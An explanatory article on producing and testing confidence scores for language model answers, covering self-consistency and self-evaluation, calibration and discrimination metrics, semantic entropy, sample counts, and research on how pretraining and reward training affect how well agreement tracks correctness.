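# Self-consistency and self-evaluation as ways to get confidence scores from language models

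## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. A language model is a program that writes by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a very large body of text. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so the writing alone reveals little about whether an answer is correct. Two families of methods are widely used to produce confidence scores. Self-consistency methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The term "self-consistency" originally referred to taking a majority vote among several answers to improve accuracy, but here it means computing a confidence score from their agreement. Self-evaluation methods show the model an answer it has given and ask it to judge whether the answer is right.

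Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual knowledge built for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law and health. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which also includes those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates for October 2026 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

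These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they do not measure how much it knows. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when a model declines. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon scored higher, at 54, despite having fewer right answers, because it gave fewer wrong ones.

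Part of the cause is how developers and testers grade models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, so models gain by attempting every question. This habit can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But a model that declines more often still decides for the user whether to answer, using a cutoff the user cannot see. A confidence score lets users set the cutoff themselves.

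### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. Raising a setting called the sampling temperature makes the text more varied.

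These probabilities can't always serve directly as a confidence score, because multiplying them together gives the probability of one exact string of words, while a user cares about the meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different strings but the same answer. A model can spread its probability over many correct phrasings, so that each one has a low probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that the whole answer was a single token. In that format, the probabilities from the largest models tested were close to how often the answers were right.

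That result dates from 2022, and Kadavath and colleagues obtained it mainly with pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text (many papers call them base models). A post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards preferred outputs. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities from such models did not match accuracy well until the temperature was adjusted. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, likewise note that the match often worsens after post-training. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out its working before its final answer. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, which the 2022 study did not test, so its finding needs to be tested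 on them before anyone relies on it for these models.

### One answer, scored both ways

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the most known moons. The answer has changed in recent decades as astronomers found more moons, so the training text contains both "Jupiter" and "Saturn". To score the answer by self-consistency, the user samples ten replies. If eight name Saturn and two name Jupiter, the confidence in Saturn is 0.8. To score it by self-evaluation, the user shows the model the question and the answer "Saturn" and asks whether the answer is correct. The score can be the probability the model assigns to the word "True", known as P(True), which might be 0.9. Or the model can write out a figure such as "95%", a stated confidence that many papers call verbalized confidence.

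The three scores for this answer differ, and none of the procedures checked the answer against an outside source. One answer can't show whether any of the procedures gives reliable scores, so a tester collects a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, records a score for each reply, marks each reply right or wrong, and compares the scores with the marks.

### Calibration and discrimination

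Confidence scores can do well or badly on this comparison in two separate ways, which two hypothetical models illustrate. Both models answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 0.95 to its seven right answers and 0.90 to its three wrong ones.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Model A meets this exactly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

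ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A perfect ECE is 0. Model A achieves this because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. Model B's average confidence is 0.935 and its accuracy is 0.7, so its ECE is 0.235 if all ten answers share a bin. If the 0.90s and the 0.95s fall into separate bins, the ECE rises to 0.305, even though the model hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of answers, can change which method comes out ahead. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, whereas *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten of equal width. ECE figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

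Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale. The AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures this. The curve plots the share of right answers above a cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cutoff moves along the scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher.

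Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 such pairs. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 21, so its AUROC is 1. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tie earns half credit, so Model A's AUROC is 0.5. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, or badly calibrated but perfect at telling them apart. The second case is easy to produce on purpose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

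Some studies report only how well confidence scores rank answers, sometimes with good reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so because stated confidences are often poorly scaled and because agreement among a few samples is a coarse measure. With ten samples, it can only change in steps of 0.1. Either signal may rank answers sensibly even if its values mean little as probabilities, so a high AUROC in such a study is not evidence that answers marked 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

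The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.935 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.235 (one bin) or 0.305 (two) |
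| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.245 |

Model B ranks its answers perfectly but has the worse Brier score. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Model A has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.21. Model B earns the largest possible credit, 0.21, but has a miscalibration penalty of 0.245, nearly all of it from the three wrong answers at 0.90, so its score is 0.245. Because the Brier score measures both calibration and separation, it is a safer target for tuning than ECE. Lamb and colleagues used it to choose their settings because optimizing calibration alone can lead to a degenerate solution. A constant score like Model A's is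 the most obvious example.

### Where the marks come from

All these measures depend on marking answers correctly, which is harder than it sounds, even for short answers. Lamb and colleagues first look for the reference answer word for word in the reply, then try approximate string matching, then measure how many words the two share. If the reference gives only a year and the model gives a full date, ordinary matching could mark a correct reply wrong, so they accept any date within that year. Marking errors affect the whole comparison because a correct answer given with 0.95 confidence but marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence.

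Longer replies get lower total probabilities, and on many question sets they are also more often wrong, or more often right, than shorter ones. Lin and colleagues warn that a score can then appear to predict correctness when it only tracks length.

### Which uses need which property

Confidence scores are useful largely because they allow selective answering, in which a system answers only when the score is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Testers report coverage, which is the share of questions the system still answers, and its accuracy on those questions. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and should raise accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a 52-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). When they kept only the questions on which a sampled answer had a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy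 rose on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming tasks.

Selective answering depends first on discrimination. With a threshold of 0.92, Model B answers seven questions and gets all seven right. No threshold helps Model A, which answers every question at thresholds up to 0.7 and none at higher thresholds. Uses that need only a ranking, such as sending the most doubtful tenth of a day's answers to a human reviewer, also depend first on discrimination.

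Other uses depend on the actual value of the score. A company that wants to estimate how many of 1,000 answers are wrong can subtract each score from 100% and add up the results. Model A's scores give the correct estimate of 300, even though they don't show which answers are wrong. Model B's scores would give an estimate of 65. A patient or a lawyer who reads "90%" beside an answer will also take it as a probability, and any program that weighs the score against the harm of a mistake will use it as one.

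When wrong answers lose points, choosing a threshold for answering depends on both properties. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, as in the Artificial Analysis test, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. If a wrong answer loses four points, that chance must exceed 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, Model A would decline all ten questions and score zero, instead of losing five points by answering them all. Model B would answer all ten and lose five points. A threshold of 0.92 would have given Model B seven points, but finding it requires a set of questions with known answers, and it stays good only as long as new questions resemble that set.

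## Measuring agreement among sampled short answers

Self-consistency turns repeated answers into a confidence score in four steps. The user samples K replies to the same question, reduces each reply to its final answer, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes a score from the group sizes. In the earlier moons example, the groups held eight and two answers, so the score was 0.8. The choices made at each step can change the score, even when the answers are only a word or two long.

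### From majority voting to confidence

The procedure began as a way to get more answers right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering arithmetic and commonsense problems. The usual practice was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces a single reply. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 replies and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

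One of the problems is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 because the reply didn't subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled replies reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The software took the first number after "The answer is" as each reply's vote.

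The team also tried weighting each vote by the reply's length-adjusted probability. This gave 74.1%, about the same as plain counting, because the adjusted probabilities were very close to each other. That result is useful for confidence scores too, since counting works even when a developer hides a model's token probabilities.

Wang and colleagues also suggested, almost as an aside, treating low agreement among replies as a sign of low confidence. On GSM8K, they found a high correlation between accuracy and the percentage of replies that agreed with the most common answer. This suggests that agreement can help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it doesn't show that the percentage is calibrated, meaning that it matches the probability that the answer is correct.

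Counting votes also requires a rule for when two answers match. Such a rule is easy to write for numbers in a fixed format but harder for free text. The 2022 paper limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but noted that it could extend to free text given a good test of whether two replies agree.

### Grouping answers that mean the same thing

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a test for whether two answers mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small language model checks this by classifying pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its input includes the question with each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" doesn't assert anything on its own.

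The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, in both directions, and either adds it to a matching cluster or starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, which take little compute compared with generating the answers. Checking only the first member assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This can fail because the classifier sometimes accepts near matches, so the same answers in a different order can produce different clusters. Kuhn and colleagues rarely saw this cause problems.

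The classifier was right on 92.7% of 300 hand-labelled examples from TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without any source text, and on about 95% of 300 from CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. Its accuracy fell to 61% at a very high sampling temperature, where many answers were nonsense. Lamb and colleagues later audited the clusters for 100 questions, with ten answers each, using Claude 4.5 as a judge and reviewing its verdicts by hand. They found 94% of the clusterings correct. Most of the errors separated differently worded versions of "I don't know", which does little harm because it lowers the agreement on questions the model couldn't answer anyway.

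Other errors are more damaging:

- **Numbers.** Classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty". If six replies use the digits and four use the word, the share comes out at 0.6 when it should be 1. Lamb and colleagues fixed this by converting all numbers to digits first.
- **Dates.** Classifiers struggle with mixed formats and can merge dates that are close but different, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". This makes agreement look higher than it is. Converting every date to the same year-month-day format removes the problem.
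- **Level of detail.** A full date entails its year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the two-way test keeps them apart.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example of the last problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the software put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a likely error. A standard date format wouldn't fix this, because whether the day matters depends on what the user wants to know. Their classifier, the general-purpose model GPT-3.5, agreed well with human raters but still made mistakes of this kind.

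### Turning group sizes into a score

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the fractions of the K answers that fall into each cluster, from largest to smallest. Three scores are in common use:

majority share = p₁

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

first-second gap = p₁ − p₂

Suppose ten answers split 6, 3 and 1. The majority share is 0.6, and the gap between the top two shares is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. Higher entropy means less confidence. It is zero when all ten answers agree and about 2.30 nats when all ten differ.

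Kuhn and colleagues originally computed the entropy from token probabilities, adding up the probabilities of all the answers in a cluster. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the exact strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a version that uses only the fraction of answers in each cluster, as in the formula above, and found that it performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

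Answers with the same meaning also need to be grouped before measuring the gap between the top two. Kuhn and colleagues tested the difference in probability between a model's two most likely strings and got an AUROC of 0.54 on CoQA, barely better than chance. The two strings are often the same answer in different words, so a small difference between them may not mean the model is unsure.

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) turns entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of different answers and subtracting the result from 1. The table shows all of these scores for several ways ten answers could split.

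| Split of ten answers | Majority share | Entropy (nats) | Confidence from entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The scores differ in how they handle minority answers. The majority share is the same however those answers are distributed. The gap between the top two answers gives less confidence when there is one strong rival than when there are several weak ones, while plain entropy does the opposite. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers can reverse its order, so that an 8, 1, 1 split gets more confidence than an 8, 2 split. Two papers that both report "entropy" may therefore rank the same questions differently if only one of them normalizes it.

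Each answer has its own share, so in the 6, 3, 1 example the second answer has a confidence of 0.3. Entropy, however, gives one number for the whole question, so the user still has to decide which answer it applies to. Farquhar and colleagues generated that answer separately, at a low temperature. Lamb and colleagues took it from the most confident cluster, which generally gave a higher AUROC.

### Which score works best

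Lyu and colleagues compared the three scores on eleven models and nine sets of reasoning problems, including math, planning and family relationships. They sampled 40 replies per question, used the majority answer, and measured the Brier score, where lower is better. The last column gives the best result they obtained for the same model without measuring agreement.

| Model | Majority share | Confidence from entropy | Gap | Best alternative |
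|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 (P(True)) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.474 (token probability) |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.204 | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.389 (token probability) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 (token probability) |
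| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 (token probability) |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 (token probability) |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 (token probability) |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 (token probability) |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned with human feedback | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 (token probability) |

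The majority share did best for seven of the eleven models, and which of the three scores was used usually mattered much less than whether agreement was used at all. However, Lyu and colleagues tested P(True) only on Codex, where it came fairly close to the agreement scores. For the open models, they compared agreement only with raw token probabilities, a weak baseline.

Agreement didn't always produce good confidence scores. For the last Olmo model, all three agreement scores had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Instruction tuning made the Brier score higher, and therefore worse, for both Mistral and Olmo. Larger LLaMA models did better than smaller ones, although part of that improvement may reflect their higher accuracy.

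Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap or entropy for models trained with both instruction tuning and human feedback, and the majority share for the rest. They warn that they tested few tasks and that their evidence on human feedback comes from a single pair of Olmo models. The pattern may arise because the gap can never exceed the majority share. Using the gap therefore tends to help when a model's replies agree more often than they are right, and to hurt otherwise. A user with a few hundred marked answers can check which situation applies. This is safer than choosing a score by the model's training history, especially as the eleven models in the study are now old.

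### How many samples to draw

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model would produce an answer. The standard error of a share p from K samples, which measures how much the share typically varies between sets of samples, is √(p(1 − p)/K). For a share of 0.6 with ten samples, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15, so a second set of ten could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. Forty samples would halve the error, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 96. The gap between the top two shares is noisier. In the 6, 3, 1 example, its standard error is about 0.28, almost as large as the gap itself.

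A model can get an agreement score of 1.0 on ten samples even if it sometimes gives other answers. If it gives one answer 80% of the time, all ten samples will match that answer in about one run in nine.

In experiments, however, extra samples soon stop helping much. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Calibration improved up to about ten samples and then began to level off, while AUROC hardly changed. Kuhn and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement beyond ten. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and saw Brier scores level off at 15 to 20 samples on three of the four datasets they examined, but three to five samples already gave much better estimates than one.

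Calibration suffers more than ranking partly because small samples exaggerate the winning answer's share. With one sample, the share is always 1. If a model is equally likely to give any of three answers, the winning share among three samples averages 0.63, although each answer's probability is 0.33. This makes the scores too high as probabilities, but it changes their order less because it raises the scores for many questions at once.

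These plateaus describe averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, where much of the random error cancels out, but it doesn't cancel out for a single answer. Five samples may be enough to pick out the most doubtful answers in a large batch, and ten to twenty are reasonable when the scores themselves matter. If an important decision depends on whether one answer scores above or below 0.6, even twenty samples leave a standard error of 0.11. Each extra sample requires generating another full reply, and more samples won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

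### Questions with several right answers

Agreement also falls when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with headache drugs. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model gives "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 replies, for a confidence of 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it gives "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. Again 18 of the 20 replies are right, but the confidence is now 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen. Better clustering can't help, because the two answers mean different things.

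To measure the effect, the team built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. Some questions, for example, asked for one person who won a given award between two dates. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement fell almost three times as much for this model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, because the larger model could produce more of the correct answers and its replies were spread across more of them.

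Mixing questions of different kinds makes agreement hard to interpret, because a score of 0.4 could mean either confusion or a choice among good answers. If every question had six right answers, a user could lower the cutoff to compensate. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on questions with one right answer and 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds. Semantic entropy likewise fell from 0.789 to 0.725.

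The proposed fix, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, adds up the probabilities of all the plausible answers instead of using only the most likely one's. It groups the samples by meaning, adds the token-based probabilities of the replies in each group, drops groups below a small cutoff, and sums the rest. If ibuprofen has a probability of 0.6 and acetaminophen 0.3, the confidence is 0.9. Wang and colleagues found that a cutoff of zero worked about as well as a tuned one. With a zero cutoff, the grouping step is unnecessary because the score is just the sum of the probabilities of all the samples.

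This only works with the model's actual probabilities. If the software used the fractions of samples instead, with no cutoff, they would add up to 1 for every question, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The actual probabilities can add up to less than 1 because the samples may cover only a small part of what the model could have written. A model with two strong candidates puts most of its probability on them, while a model that is guessing may spread it over hundreds of names, so twenty samples capture very little of it.

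With no cutoff, the method had an AUROC of 0.805 on single-answer questions and 0.767 on the full mixture, compared with 0.753 for agreement. It recovers some of the lost AUROC but still does worse on the mixture than on single-answer questions. These figures measure only ranking, although the paper describes the results as calibration.

The method also misses cases where a model is split between incompatible answers. If a model gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.5 and "Jupiter" 0.5, the sum is 1, although only one of them can have the most moons. The majority share would be about 0.5, which reflects the model's uncertainty much better. The two methods performed about equally well on the single-answer questions, so such splits apparently did little harm there. They could do more harm on questions where the training text supports two competing answers, as it does for the moons.

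Wordy replies could also cause trouble because length lowers a reply's probability, and the benchmark used short answers to questions built from fixed templates. The method also needs token probabilities. If a model returns only text, a user can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a narrower question with only one right answer, such as which drug is the active ingredient in a named product.

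## Why agreement tracks correctness, and when it stops doing so

Agreement can estimate the chance that an answer is right only if, for example, the answers a model gives 70% of the time are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this, but later training with rewards can undo it.

### How pretraining could calibrate agreement

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss, which penalizes giving low probability to the text that comes next. For a whole answer, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that exact string. The loss doesn't account for meaning, so it isn't obvious why the share of sampled answers with a given meaning should match the chance that those answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation.

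They sort all possible replies into classes by meaning, like the semantic clusters described earlier. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable class. We can estimate this probability from the share of sampled replies that give the majority answer.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment would lower its loss. Multiply the probability of every reply in the top class by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The top class falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and everything else rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The correct answer becomes less probable on 60% of the questions and more probable on the other 40%, so the average change in loss is:

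0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.023

If the top answer had been right 70% of the time, no adjustment of this kind would have helped. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence can lower its loss. They also proved that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

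Nakkiran and colleagues then conjecture that pretraining has already made every improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn. They cite an earlier proof of a weaker result, that the best network in a slightly larger family can be improved only slightly in this way. Real training may not find the best network, but the conjecture is fairly modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible overall.

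A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making the adjustment above before any answer has appeared. Suppose the reply to a question about France's capital can start with "Paris", which always leads to the top answer, "Rome", which never does, or "The", which does 70% of the time. The model would multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.643, leave "Rome" alone and multiply "The" by 0.75 (0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3), then rescale. It therefore needs to estimate, at each token, how likely the reply is to reach the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, given these estimates, a small extra computation produces the adjusted probabilities. Their proof shows that a network could perform this computation, but doesn't show that training would find it.

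These steps suggest that a pretrained model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything, even if it can't identify the correct one. This is easy when the question is the capital of France but hard for a long math problem, where the final answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written.

The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on a test built from common human misconceptions. It also concerns calibration, not discrimination, so the earlier Model A, whose confidence is always 0.7, would satisfy it.

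### Tests on pretrained and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on open models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the mostly harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). For each question, the team drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

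Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated about as well as much larger ones, even though they got fewer answers right. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually because their agreement was higher than their accuracy. When pretrained models used chain-of-thought on math, their agreement was well below their accuracy.

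A further experiment tested the proposed cause more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to pretrained Qwen2.5 models and training them to state, immediately after reading a GSM8K question, the final answers the original model would give. Across five model sizes and three answer styles, models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The answers that were hard to predict came mainly from chain-of-thought. This result supports the theory more strongly than the overall pattern does, because the test predicts where calibration will fail without using the correct answers. It is still a correlation among 15 combinations of size and style, from one model family on one dataset.

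### What reward training does to agreement

Reinforcement learning favors a different spread of answers from pretraining. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports answer A with 60% probability and answer B with 40%. If the model gives A with probability q and otherwise gives B, its average training loss is lowest when q = 0.6. Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is:

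0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q = 1. The model should therefore always answer A, which makes its agreement 100% while its accuracy on such questions stays at 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reward training can in practice put much of a model's probability on a single output.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was only pretrained. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies using the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third had both, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the preferred one. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better.

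In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, which had already had reinforcement learning, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, which the share of samples giving that label would approach with enough samples at temperature 1. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE from between 0.132 and 0.196 to between 0.013 and 0.040. After GRPO it was still 0.108 to 0.189, and after DPO 0.100 to 0.172. The damage is therefore reversible, at least in a small model tested on the kinds of task it was retrained on. It also isn't universal, since GLM-4, one of the five models tested without extra training, had an ECE below 0.09 on all four tasks.

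Studies of longer writing also find less variety after post-training, but they don't attribute all of it to rewards. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that stories from instruction-tuned models varied much less in meaning than those from pretrained models, and that this variety generally fell further as the instruction-tuned models got larger. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related models through their training stages. The one trained to reason lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning restored some variety of meaning on most tasks. The other lost most of its variety during DPO. Less variety isn't always a calibration problem, though, since agreement should rise when a model gets more answers right.

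### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement tracks correctness when post-trained models answer difficult questions. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Several people often sampled the same question, so Ding could check whether the same error recurred under different prompts.

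The study had six test conditions, three of which used GPT-4.1 mini with direct prompts. In all six, and on both benchmarks, agreement was positively correlated with whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. These are weak to moderate, although a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1, and its maximum is about 0.87 when half the answers are right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes Ding's data, adds runs on newer models, and reports AUROCs for agreement of 0.61 to 0.85.

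The GPQA results show why a moderate correlation isn't enough to justify trusting high scores. An "entry" here is one person's set of 50 samples for one question.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority accuracy | ECE | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
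| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its entries, and 48% of those were wrong. It was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, so its extra agreement carried little information. The course participants hadn't recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. Each model's majority answer was correct on 48% of the questions, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini. This pattern fits the account of reward training above, but Ding didn't test its cause or include the pretrained version of GPT-4.1 in the comparison.

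### Why chain-of-thought can help or hurt

Chain-of-thought lowered the ECE of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.30 to 0.22, but it worsened the calibration of Nakkiran and colleagues' pretrained models. These results are compatible because the models were not equally well calibrated without chain-of-thought.

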